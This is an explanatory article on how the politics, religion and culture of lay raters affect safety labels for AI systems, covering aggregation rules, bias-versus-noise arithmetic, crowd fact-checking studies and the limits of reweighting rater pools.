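# Political, cultural and religious bias among lay raters of AI systems, and what it does to safety judgements

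## Who rates AI systems, and how their ratings become safety labels

Companies that build chatbots and image generators rely heavily on people to tell them when a system's output is harmful, offensive, slanted or false. Many of these people are lay raters, who have no specialist training and whom a company or research group pays or invites to judge the output. Developers mainly use the ratings to score and compare models, or to train a model to behave differently.

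Parties, religions and cultures differ on what is offensive, harmful or politically slanted, so the make-up of the rater pool (all the people whose ratings go into a dataset or test) may matter a good deal. A label may lean the same way as most of the raters in the pool, though opposite leanings in equal numbers may cancel out. Much of the evidence is American, and much of it concerns social media comments or politicians' statements, because researchers were already paying crowds to label such material before chatbots became common.

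### From the rating screen to the label

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a joke to tell at a priest's retirement party, and the chatbot offers one about a priest who loses the collection money at the races. The company shows the request and the answer to five raters and asks them to score how harmful the answer is, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The raters give 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4.

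The company uses a combining rule to turn the five ratings into one label. The mean is 1.6 and the median, the middle rating, is 1. For a majority vote, the company first picks a cut-off. If a rating of 2 or more counts as "harmful", three of the five raters have called the joke safe, and "safe" goes into the dataset. If the company took the highest rating instead, it would label the joke extremely harmful. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, considered using the highest rating for a large set of online comments, but chose the median because a single outlier among five raters often decided the result. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that settle disputes by simple majority, 27 that bring in additional raters and nine that discard the disputed items.

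The final "safe" label doesn't show that one rater gave a 3 and another a 4. If both are practising Catholics, the company may have a missed harm, meaning an item labelled safe that some group would judge unsafe.

The company can then use the labels in testing and training. In a test, it might put 1,000 requests to the chatbot and report the share of answers labelled "safe". In preference training, it adjusts the chatbot to produce more of what raters scored highly. This usually starts with comparisons. Suppose the chatbot also wrote a milder joke, about the length of the priest's sermons, and raters choose between the two. The company uses many thousands of such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. A standard formula gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).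 If 70% of raters prefer the sermon joke, the best-fitting scores put it ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The other 30% reduce the gap but don't change which joke scores higher. The company then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, including to requests that no rater saw. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly, and developers also use AI models as raters.

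How to interpret disagreement between raters depends on whether their instructions ask them to apply a shared set of rules or to give their own opinions. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a dataset of AI-generated images with both kinds of rating. Trained raters follow written guidelines and mark each image safe or unsafe, while crowd raters score it from 0 to 4 according to their own perception. Disagreement among the trained raters suggests that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, but disagreement among the crowd raters may be what the researchers set out to collect.

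Raters also misread instructions. In DICES-350, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations with 123 raters on each, raters had to judge the chatbot's response, so a polite refusal of a vile request should count as safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that raters had instead labelled the entire exchange. A rater who marks such a refusal "unsafe" may have misread the task rather than hold an unusual view of safety, and comparisons between groups of raters need to account for this.

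### Questions for lay raters and questions for specialists

Lay raters mostly get questions that an ordinary reader can answer from the text or image alone, such as whether it is offensive, could harm the person who sees it or somebody else, treats a group unfairly, or favours one political side. The DICES raters gave an overall safety judgement and separate ones on matters such as bias and profanity. The raters of AI-generated images in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) scored harm to themselves and harm to others separately, and they chose "not at all harmful" considerably more often when rating harm to themselves. Misinformation is harder to judge because a rater may have to look something up. For *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues gave crowd workers a search engine and required them to support every verdict on a politician's statement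 with a web link.

Specialists usually assess whether an AI system's answers would help someone make weapons, because lay raters are poorly placed to judge whether, for example, a recipe for a nerve agent would work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI developers frequently contract expert evaluators to look for such dangers, though only five of the 13 companies in the index named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risk. Raters' politics and religion therefore affect safety judgements mainly on contested social questions, and findings about how crowd raters judge offensive jokes do not carry over to tests for chemical weapons.

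### Bias, noise and disagreement

Suppose a thousand churchgoers give the joke about the priest an average rating of 2.5, while a thousand people with no religion give it an average of 1.0. If another thousand people from each group rated it, the averages would barely change. Bias is this kind of tendency to rate in one direction, which persists however many similar people are asked. It does not imply that either group is wrong. Calling the churchgoers biased upwards requires a reference point, such as an expert's rating or the average of the whole population, and people can disagree about which one to use.

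Noise is variation with no consistent direction. For example, a rater might give a 3 today but a 2 tomorrow, or click the wrong button. Averaging reduces noise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the average of five raters has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the average of a hundred has one of 0.1. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the raters share. Disagreement is the observed spread in the ratings, and both bias and noise can produce it.

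The distinction matters when researchers decide how many raters to hire. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues had ten people rate each of 200 comments and checked how soon the running average settled to within 10% of the final one. It had done so for 37% of the comments after two ratings and for 78% after five, so they chose to use five raters per comment. The pilot showed how many ratings it takes to reduce noise. It could not show whether the pool of raters as a whole was biased, because the final average came from that same pool.

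Researchers often express differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the odds ratio is the odds of a "harmful" rating in one group divided by the odds in a comparison group. Kumar and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.64 for LGBTQ+ raters against other raters, with the other traits in their statistical model held constant. If the other raters flag 30% of comments as toxic, their odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.64 gives odds of 0.70 for LGBTQ+ raters, or a probability of 41%. They would therefore flag 11 more comments in every hundred, not 64% more. Religion had one of the strongest associations with toxicity ratings in the same data.

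### Who the raters are

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, was for years the standard source of American raters. Its workers have tended to lean left. Of the roughly 600 whom Roitero and colleagues recruited, 47% described their views as closer to the Democrats and 22.5% chose the Republican Party as their voting preference. Four in five wanted stronger environmental regulation, and fewer than 6% called themselves very conservative. Kumar and colleagues' pool of 17,280 workers was more mixed, with 40% liberal, 27% independent and 27% conservative. In that pool, 31% said religion was very important to them and 32% said it was not important.

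The political lean of raters varies between samples. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) reports on 837 MTurk workers from December 2022, of whom 49% were Democrats and 39.5% Republicans, a much narrower gap. Deliberate efforts at balance have sometimes fallen well short. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues screened MTurk workers in advance to get a politically diverse group, but 59% of their 641 raters were liberal and 29% conservative. A pilot study in *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) opened its MTurk task only to self-described conservatives, but sign-ups stalled well before the numbers reached parity. Conservative raters seem to have been scarce on MTurk as well as under-recruited.

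Much academic work now uses Prolific, a platform that specialises in recruiting research participants. Its ordinary samples lean left too, though less sharply. In 2024 the Sentience Institute ran the same survey on Prolific and on a nationally representative American sample. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), the national sample averaged 3.14 and the Prolific sample 2.83, according to the institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*. Protestants made up 32% of both samples. Catholics made up 28% of the national sample but 19% of the Prolific sample, while agnostics made up 5% and 14%. Atheists were 10% of the Prolific sample and too few to list in the national one. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, which compares the two samples, reports in its abstract that the Prolific participants were also more educated and had more experience with AI. These differences remained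 even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

Researchers who want political balance can buy American samples from Prolific that are representative by political affiliation. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) used the platform's party quotas, and its sample was 31% Democrats, 43% independents and 26% Republicans. The Democratic share rose when the researchers asked participants which party they generally leaned towards, because many of the independents leaned Democratic. The quota had balanced the party labels people chose, but not quite their underlying leanings. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) recruited about 5,000 Prolific participants in roughly equal numbers of conservatives, moderates and liberals, which shows that the platform can now supply conservatives in large numbers. That sample was more educated than the country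 and had a smaller share of independents.

A simple example shows how much these proportions could matter. If liberals rate a certain kind of joke half a point above the reference, conservatives rate it half a point below, and everyone else matches it, the biases cancel in a crowd with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. In the pool of Kumar and colleagues, the net bias (each group's bias weighted by its share of the pool) would be 0.40 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5, or about 0.07 of a point. In the pool of Sap and colleagues, it would be 0.15. Neither is large on a five-point scale, but either could change the label of an item close to the cut-off. The example also assumes that the two groups' biases are equal in size. If they differ, even a crowd with equal numbers of each group will be biased.

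Crowd workers do a smaller share of rating and labelling tasks than they used to. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 such tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Crowdsourcing supplied the people for 47% of the tasks in 2018–2021 and 25% in 2022–2025. The share using other specified groups, such as students, hired assistants and experts, grew from 32% to 53%. Papers on hate speech, bias and similar social topics still relied on crowds more than other papers did. There is no record of these other groups' politics and religion comparable to the one for MTurk workers.

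### What goes unrecorded

Studies rarely record raters' politics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found them reported for one of 766 tasks from 2018–2021 and 14 of 1,901 from 2022–2025. These counts could be somewhat off, because the team used a language model to identify such reports and could not test how well it did so, as the hand-checked validation papers contained none. Many of the tasks were not political, but even if all 15 reports came from the 543 tasks on subjective or social language, they would cover under 3% of those tasks. The audit had no category for religion. Raters' nation of origin, a rough stand-in for culture, was reported for 3% of the 2022–2025 tasks.

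Hate speech research does only a little better at reporting who the raters were. Of the datasets covered in *Web(er) of Hate*, 78, more than half, gave no information about their raters, and three gave political leanings. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) uses five datasets selected because they record raters' traits. Two include politics and two include religion, but only the one from Kumar and colleagues has both. Researchers often publish only the combined label, a practice criticized in *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), and then nobody can check which group was outvoted.

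Part of the reason is that the participant data Prolific let researchers export in June 2025, as listed in *SCOOTER* (2025), included age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and employment, but not politics or religion. Researchers who want those have to ask for them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared a survey sample with Prolific's 101,954 active American workers, and the traits available for that comparison also left out politics and religion. Even projects that set out to be diverse tend to use the same categories. The crowd raters of AI-generated images in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, for example, came from groups defined by gender, ethnicity and age.

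The laboratories that train the leading models have published even less. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model built with preference training, did describe a team of about 40 contractors, 19 of whom answered a voluntary survey on gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. Wan and colleagues found little such openness when they scored companies' disclosures about their flagship models as of May 2025. Companies averaged 31% on the 12 questions about how they acquire data, which include where they get new human-written data, what instructions they give the workers and how they pay them. Anthropic scored 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. IBM scored 100%, but none of the index's 100 questions covers data workers' politics or religion, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing either. Anyone who wants to know whether rater bias affects a commercial model has to extrapolate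 from academic rater pools to company ones without knowing how similar they are.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this incomplete record. Some expect opposing biases to cancel if the crowd is balanced and large enough for the noise to average out. Others think rater bias skews the result, because real pools are seldom balanced and the groups in them do not err by equal amounts in opposite directions. Others think a rater's background matters little, because party or religion predicts only a small part of how a given person will rate a given answer. Still others see the differences between groups as legitimate disagreement about what counts as harm rather than as error, and think a single label hides that disagreement.

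## The case that opposing biases cancel in a balanced crowd

Researchers who expect biases to cancel accept that Democrats and Republicans will judge the same item differently and that both may be wrong about it. They claim that the two sides' errors point in opposite directions and are of similar size. If so, a company would need only a large balanced crowd, in which the opposing groups count equally, and would not have to find unbiased raters, who may not exist.

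### The error in an averaged rating

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, treat a judgement as the sum of the truth, an offset that the rater's group shares, and the individual rater's noise. In symbols, a rater from group *g* gives an item the rating

x = θ + b_g + ε

where θ is the item's true value, b_g is the group's bias, and ε is noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

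Now take the mean of *n* ratings. The true value stays as it was. The group biases average out to the net bias, B. The noise averages out to some small leftover amount, e. The crowd therefore misses the true value by B + e, and its squared error is B² + 2Be + e². The middle term has an expected value of zero, because the noise has no consistent direction. The last term has an expected value of σ²/n, provided that one rater's noise is independent of another's. This leaves

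expected squared error = B² + σ²/n

Hiring more raters shrinks only the second term. Reducing B² takes a change in the mix of raters or in the raters' own biases.

Suppose liberals rate a certain kind of answer 0.6 points above its true value, conservatives rate it 0.6 points below, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. A single rater has an expected squared error of 0.36 + 1, or 1.36, so a typical miss is about 1.2 points. With 50 liberals and 50 conservatives, the biases cancel (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0), and the standard error of the mean is 1/√100, or 0.1. The average rating from 100 liberals would typically miss by 0.61 points, and adding liberals until there were a million would only reduce the miss to 0.6.

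The biases don't have to match exactly for balance to help. If the conservatives' bias were −0.4 instead of −0.6, the balanced crowd's net bias would be 0.1 and its typical miss about 0.14, still far smaller than any single rater's. But the company would gain little by hiring more than a hundred raters, because net bias would then account for most of the error. Fixing the numbers of liberals and conservatives in advance also helps. If the company instead drew 100 people at random from an evenly divided population, the mix would vary and the standard error would rise from 0.10 to about 0.12.

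Joaquin Navajas and colleagues deliberately produced opposing biases in experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*. They asked people questions such as how many bridges there are in Paris. Some participants first had to say whether the number was above or below 10, and others whether it was above or below 349. These starting points pulled estimates down or up and made individuals less accurate than participants who had seen no starting point, but the average of all the pulled estimates was more accurate than the average of the estimates made without one. However, Navajas and colleagues created this balance by choosing one very low number and one very high one, and nobody arranges for the biases of political parties and religions to fall on both sides of the right answer.

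### What the two crowd theorems require

Nicolas de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to majority votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that voters choose independently and that each has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. With *p* at 0.6, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With *p* at 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

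Later versions of the theorem allow *p* to differ between voters, as it may when they are partisan. The majority in a large crowd is then very likely to be right if the average *p* is clearly above one half. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans recognise that a story flattering Republicans is false. In a balanced crowd of 100, about 60 people will vote correctly, and the majority will be right about 98% of the time even though most Republicans are wrong. With figures of 60% and 30%, only about 45 people would vote correctly, and the majority would usually be wrong. The votes also need to be independent, and they are less so when a misleading headline fools many raters in the same way.

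For numerical ratings, the social scientist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem applies:

(crowd's error)² = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their ratings

The crowd's rating is the mean, and the variance measures how widely individual ratings spread around it. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* states the result in words: the more diverse a crowd, the more it outperforms its average member. The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds even if the raters are not independent or competent. It does require a true value and numerical ratings that are combined by taking their mean.

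Diversity alone doesn't make a crowd accurate, though. If the true value is 2, two raters who answer 2.6 and 1.4 have an average squared error of 0.36 and a variance of 0.36, so their mean has no error. Two raters who answer 2.6 and 2.2 have an average squared error of 0.20 but a variance of 0.04, so the squared error of their mean is 0.16. The second pair are more accurate individually, but their mean is less accurate because both err upwards. Neither theorem can establish that Democrats' and Republicans' errors cancel like the first pair's. That requires comparing their ratings with a trusted reference.

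### Small crowds against professional fact-checkers

Most such comparisons use news stories and take professional fact-checkers' judgements as the reference. The best-known is *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Facebook gave the team links to 796 articles that its systems had selected because they concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be misleading, or were spreading widely. The team dropped dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then chose 207 of the rest at random. Facebook's software classed 109 of these as political.

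The lay raters were 1,128 Americans from MTurk. Each rated 20 articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence, and spent an average of 36 seconds on each. Half of them also saw the publisher's web domain. The raters scored each article on seven scales, including whether the event had happened and whether the article was reliable and unbiased, and the team averaged the seven scores. Three professional fact-checkers read the full articles, researched them online and answered the same questions.

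Allen and colleagues then simulated balanced crowds by drawing equal numbers of raters who preferred the Democrats and the Republicans for each article and averaging their ratings. They repeated this 1,000 times for each crowd size from two to 26. Their benchmark was the average correlation between one fact-checker's ratings and another's, which was 0.62 (1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated). All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles.

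Crowds of eight who could see the publisher reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below the fact-checkers' correlation with each other. Crowds who could not see the publisher needed 12 raters to do as well. From 22 raters upwards, crowds who saw the publisher agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. A crowd of 26, given one true article and one that was not true, would rate the true one higher 86% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other less on political stories (0.56) than on other stories (0.69), but the crowd agreed with them equally well on both.

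The comparison somewhat overstates how well the crowd did. As Resnick and colleagues point out, Allen's team scored the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers but scored each fact-checker against a single colleague, whose ratings are noisier and so harder to match. When both are scored against a single fact-checker, the average of 50 lay raters does slightly worse than one professional. This is still a good result for people who had read two sentences, but it is weaker than the claim that eight of them can match an expert.

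It is also unclear how much partisan biases cancelling contributed to the crowd's success. Allen and colleagues argue that partisans who distort their answers will probably do so symmetrically, so that the distortions cancel in balanced ratings, but they did not measure this directly. Their comparison of the parties fits this argument poorly. Crowds of 26 Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than crowds of 26 Republicans did, even on non-political articles, and the balanced crowd did about as well as the Democratic one. If the parties' errors had been equal and opposite, the balanced crowd should have beaten both. Allen and colleagues' own explanation is that poor raters mostly add noise, which averaging removes, while better raters supply the signal. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (2023) also found a gap between the parties.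 Its main set of stories contained more false items that favoured Republicans, but the researchers repeated their analysis with an evened-out set.

A correlation also doesn't reveal a bias that is the same for every item. If all the raters scored every article a full point too high, their correlation with the fact-checkers wouldn't change. A company that used such a crowd to label everything above a fixed cut-off as "harmful" would get many labels wrong. The findings of Allen and colleagues therefore show that a balanced crowd can put articles in roughly the right order, which is what a platform needs for ranking a news feed. They are less informative about whether the crowd's average rating is at the right level.

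### Evidence that partisan biases are symmetrical

*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a 2024 review by Cameron Martel, Jennifer Allen, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, contains the strongest statement of the view that opposing biases cancel. They find that crowd ratings correlate strongly with fact-checkers' ratings across studies with different designs, materials and participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they also argue that Democrats and Republicans are each more likely to flag the other side's content as misleading, and that because this tendency is symmetrical, it essentially cancels out in a politically balanced crowd. The dangers they list include a popular falsehood winning the vote and political groups coordinating attacks on content they dislike.

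This symmetry is plausible for news because the direction of the bias depends on the story. A Democrat is too hard on stories that help Republicans and too easy on stories that help Democrats, and a Republican does the reverse, so the two are likely to err in opposite directions on any given story. Averaging also works only if partisan raters still pay attention to the truth. If strong partisans flagged everything from the other side regardless of accuracy, averaging their ratings would reveal little about which stories were accurate.

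Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested this second condition in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*. They showed 2,380 Americans a feed of true, false and non-political headlines and asked them to flag the misleading ones and explain why. They also measured each person's political motivation, using strength of partisanship, political knowledge, polarisation of views and dislike of the other party. The more politically motivated participants were more biased in what they flagged, but they distinguished true from false at least as well as the less motivated. Data from Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X, showed the same pattern. Partisan bias seems to add to people's judgement of accuracy rather than replace it, much as the formula assumes. Whether the two sides are equally biased would still need separate evidence, because this finding is about individual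 raters.

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) are often cited in support of the same view. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* they asked whether people become less accurate on factual but politically charged questions when they exchange views only with members of their own party. Participants became more accurate and less polarised after seeing what others thought, even in one-party groups, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*. Becker cautions that the participants had a motive to be accurate and that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently.

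The study supports the view that partisanship need not make a crowd less accurate, but it does not show that opposing biases cancel. An all-Republican group has no Democratic bias to offset its own, so the improvement must have come from something else, presumably from worse-informed members revising their answers more than better-informed ones. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) later narrowed the finding in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that whether social influence helps or hurts a crowd depends on both how centralised the network is and how people's first estimates are distributed. Raters of AI outputs usually work alone, so they would not get any benefit from discussion anyway.

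### Weaker crowds on fresh news

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got much less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*. They selected 135 popular articles from low-quality news sources that leaned left, leaned right or had no clear leaning. About 90 Americans recruited through a survey firm judged each article within 72 hours of publication, as did professional fact-checkers from major news outlets. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the right answer.

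Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, an article by members of the team, reports that a single fact-checker agreed with the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds that used a simple vote stayed below 63%, whether drawn at random or balanced by ideology. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Machine-learning models that took the crowd's answers as input did better. The best two reached 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% on the articles used for that test.

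The team identifies three differences from the study by Allen and colleagues that could explain the gap. The team's articles all came from sources known for false stories, while Facebook's selection included mainstream outlets. The team's raters judged stories at most three days old, often before any fact-checker had written about them, whereas many of Facebook's articles were months or years old. They also received the full article, which may affect judgement differently from a headline and opening sentence.

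Resnick and colleagues could test some of this because they had new raters judge most of the articles from both studies. Lay raters agreed with journalists less on the low-quality articles than on others, but the journalists also agreed less with each other, and panels of 19 or more lay raters still outperformed panels of three journalists. The choice of articles doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, though chance might explain some of it. With only 135 articles, an accuracy of about 65% has a margin of error of eight points either way, and the gap that Resnick and colleagues examined was seven points (62% against 69%). Timing remains a serious possibility, since they too collected their ratings weeks or months after publication.

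Godel and colleagues saw no visible improvement when they balanced their crowds ideologically. If partisan bias had caused most of the crowds' mistakes, balance should have helped, at least compared with a random crowd that leaned one way. More likely, people of both parties made the same mistakes about stories designed to deceive them, when little correct information was available. In the formula, an error that both parties share does not cancel, so it remains in the net bias. Raters could also share an error when they judge a chatbot's answer that is false but fluent and confident.

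### Whether looking up evidence reduces partisan bias

Besides balancing the crowd, researchers can reduce net bias by making each group less biased before averaging the ratings. Resnick and colleagues compared three ways of asking MTurk workers how misleading an article was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some workers read the article and rated it. Others first searched for evidence and pasted in the best link they found, much as Roitero and colleagues required. A third set reviewed up to four of the searchers' links, chosen to include the favourites of liberals, moderates and conservatives. In every version of the task, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each of the 368 articles.

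The table gives the correlation between the average liberal and average conservative ratings. The Facebook articles are those Allen and colleagues used, and the popular articles come from Godel and colleagues' collection.

| Articles | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 368 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Facebook, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
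| Facebook, non-political | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Popular articles | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Searching for evidence brought liberals and conservatives closer together overall. It helped most on Facebook's political articles, where they had been furthest apart, and made almost no difference on the popular articles. Some partisan disagreement remained after the search. Ratings from two randomly chosen groups of 18 searchers correlated at 0.94. If noise were the only source of disagreement, ratings from 18 liberals and 18 conservatives should have correlated about as strongly, but their correlation was 0.88.

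Searching improved agreement with professionals too. It took about eight workers who only read the article to predict a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could, and even 54 of them could not match two journalists. Four workers who searched could match one journalist, and about 15 could match three. The workers who searched may also have been more careful, which could explain part of the improvement. Their task had a harder entry test, and 2,185 people had to start it to yield 622 qualified workers, compared with 1,530 for the reading task.

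Agreement between the parties was an imperfect guide to accuracy. Liberals and conservatives agreed most when they reviewed other people's links, but in groups of five or more, these workers predicted the journalists' ratings less well than the searchers did. Resnick and colleagues suspect that reading the same few links led them to make the same errors. A company that chose its rating process only by how well the parties agreed would have picked the less accurate method.

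The groups were again unequal when compared with professional journalists. About seven liberal searchers were enough to match three journalists, while 18 conservative searchers could not match two. Resnick and colleagues say they can't determine whether the liberals were closer to the truth or the journalists shared their political lean. If the journalists do lean liberal, a balanced crowd whose biases cancelled perfectly would look conservative by comparison.

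### Democrats and Republicans on the slant of chatbots

The nearest test on AI output is a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, described in Harrison (2025), *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers for slant. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans perceived it as stronger.

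Hall reports a later round, from late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. In each of five major models, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or independents did, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of them. All three groups rated answers higher for quality when they considered them unslanted.

The two parties' ratings were therefore offset from each other, but both parties were still responding to something in common. For the three models that both parties placed on the left, any mix of Democrats and Republicans would produce a left-leaning average, and the mix would change only how far left it was. Balance matters most for models like the other two, where a mostly Republican pool could report a left slant and a mostly Democratic pool could report none.

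It is harder to say whether the balanced average is correct. Hall writes that contested political issues have no ground truth, so the study can compare models with each other but can't calculate either party's error. Both parties could share a bias, such as hearing any firm answer as partisan. According to Harrison, Hall also acknowledges that users may perceive a factually wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted.

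Tests that don't depend on the same raters offer a partial check. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six leading models and found that most leaned left, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The exception was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both perspectives in 93% of cases. But the result depended heavily on how the Post had asked. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the Post's findings for ChatGPT with the newspaper's instructions. Without the 30-word limit on answers, the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the Post's instructions it fell to 34%. A balanced crowd would not have caught the effect of these instructions, because raters can judge only the answers that researchers show them.

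### From factual accuracy to harm

Averaging reduces noise in harm ratings just as it does in accuracy ratings, because the formula σ²/n applies whatever the question. The biases are less certain to cancel. Some judgements of harm have a factual core. For example, raters could look up evidence on whether a chatbot's advice about mixing two medicines is dangerous and converge on an answer, so the fact-checking results are a reasonable guide there. But most disputes that follow political or religious lines are about how offensive or unfair something is, and further research may not settle them. Resnick and colleagues themselves say that where differences between groups reflect values or lived experience, it may be better to reveal them than to eliminate them.

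Opposing biases are also less likely to cancel in harm ratings than in ratings of American partisan news. The United States has two main parties of similar size, and each party's supporters are suspicious of stories that help the other. Allen and colleagues regard this balance as a key feature of their setting and warn that elsewhere a majority could outvote a minority about the truth. Religions and cultures don't come in opposed pairs of equal size. A group may also be stricter than others on nearly every item, as LGBTQ+ raters tended to be in Kumar and colleagues' data, whereas a partisan's bias changes direction from item to item.

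The formula also assumes that θ, the true value, is the same for everyone. In the earlier example of the joke about the priest, a large crowd split equally between churchgoers and people with no religion would give an average harm rating of 1.75, halfway between the two groups, with hardly any noise. Researchers could check the average rating of a news story against what had happened, but they could check the joke's rating only against somebody else's.

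## The case that rater bias skews the result

Researchers who think rater bias skews results accept the formula for a crowd's error but doubt that net bias is close to zero in practice. One side may outnumber the other in the rater pool, or all the groups may lean in the same direction, so their biases don't offset each other.

### What a lopsided pool does to a label

Take a pool that is 60% liberal and 25% conservative, close to the mix in the pool of Sap and colleagues. Liberals rate a certain kind of answer 0.6 points too high, conservatives rate it 0.6 points too low, and the remaining 15% have no bias. The net bias is

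0.60 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.21

This sum does not depend on the number of raters. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 and the company keeps the mix of raters fixed, the average rating will typically miss the true value by 0.23 points with 100 raters and by 0.21 points with 10,000.

Adding raters can even make a wrong label more likely. Suppose an answer's true value is 1.9, and the company labels anything that averages 2 or more as harmful. This pool's average will settle around 2.11. With 100 raters, noise will pull the average below 2 about 14% of the time, and the company will get the right label by luck. With 10,000 raters, that will practically never happen.

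Balancing the pool doesn't remove the bias when both groups err in the same direction. If liberals rate an answer 0.6 points too high and conservatives rate it 0.2 points too high, the average rating from a pool with equal numbers of each will be 0.4 points too high, and no mix of the two can bring the net bias below 0.2. Researchers are also less likely to notice this error, because people usually look for bias when groups disagree, and these two groups are only 0.4 points apart, compared with 1.2 in the lopsided pool.

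### Reweighting and its limits

A company that knows its pool is lopsided can reweight the ratings, counting some people's more heavily than others'. Each rater's weight is their group's target share divided by its share of the pool. If the company wants to represent a population that is 35% liberal, 35% conservative and 30% neither, each liberal in the pool above gets a weight of 0.35/0.60, or 0.58. Each conservative gets 1.4 and everyone else gets 2. The biases now cancel, because 0.35 × 0.6 − 0.35 × 0.6 = 0. The result is noisier, since more of it depends on fewer people. Here, 100 weighted ratings are about as noisy as 77 unweighted ones, a modest loss of precision for removing the net bias.

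A company that weights its raters needs to know each rater's politics, which few datasets record, and needs enough people from every group. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people who rated chatbots' answers. 851 had no religious affiliation and 487 were Christian, but only 42 were Jewish, 31 were Muslim and five were Hindu. If a company wanted Hindus to count for 15% of the result, it would have to give each of the five a weight of 45, and each would determine 3% of the outcome. The result would be as noisy as one from about 200 unweighted raters.

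The problem is worse for individual answers. If five people drawn at random from this pool rated each answer, about one answer in ten would have a Muslim rater and one in 60 would have a Hindu rater. Reweighting can't help when an answer has no rater from a group, because there is no rating from that group to give more weight.

Political groups can be almost as scarce. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 MTurk workers labelled 1,000 posts about the 2024 American election. Fourteen were Democrats and three were Republicans. To give the parties equal influence, the team would have had to weight each Republican's labels almost five times as heavily as each Democrat's. The workers labelled 88 posts each on average, so at that rate the three Republicans could have covered only about a quarter of the posts.

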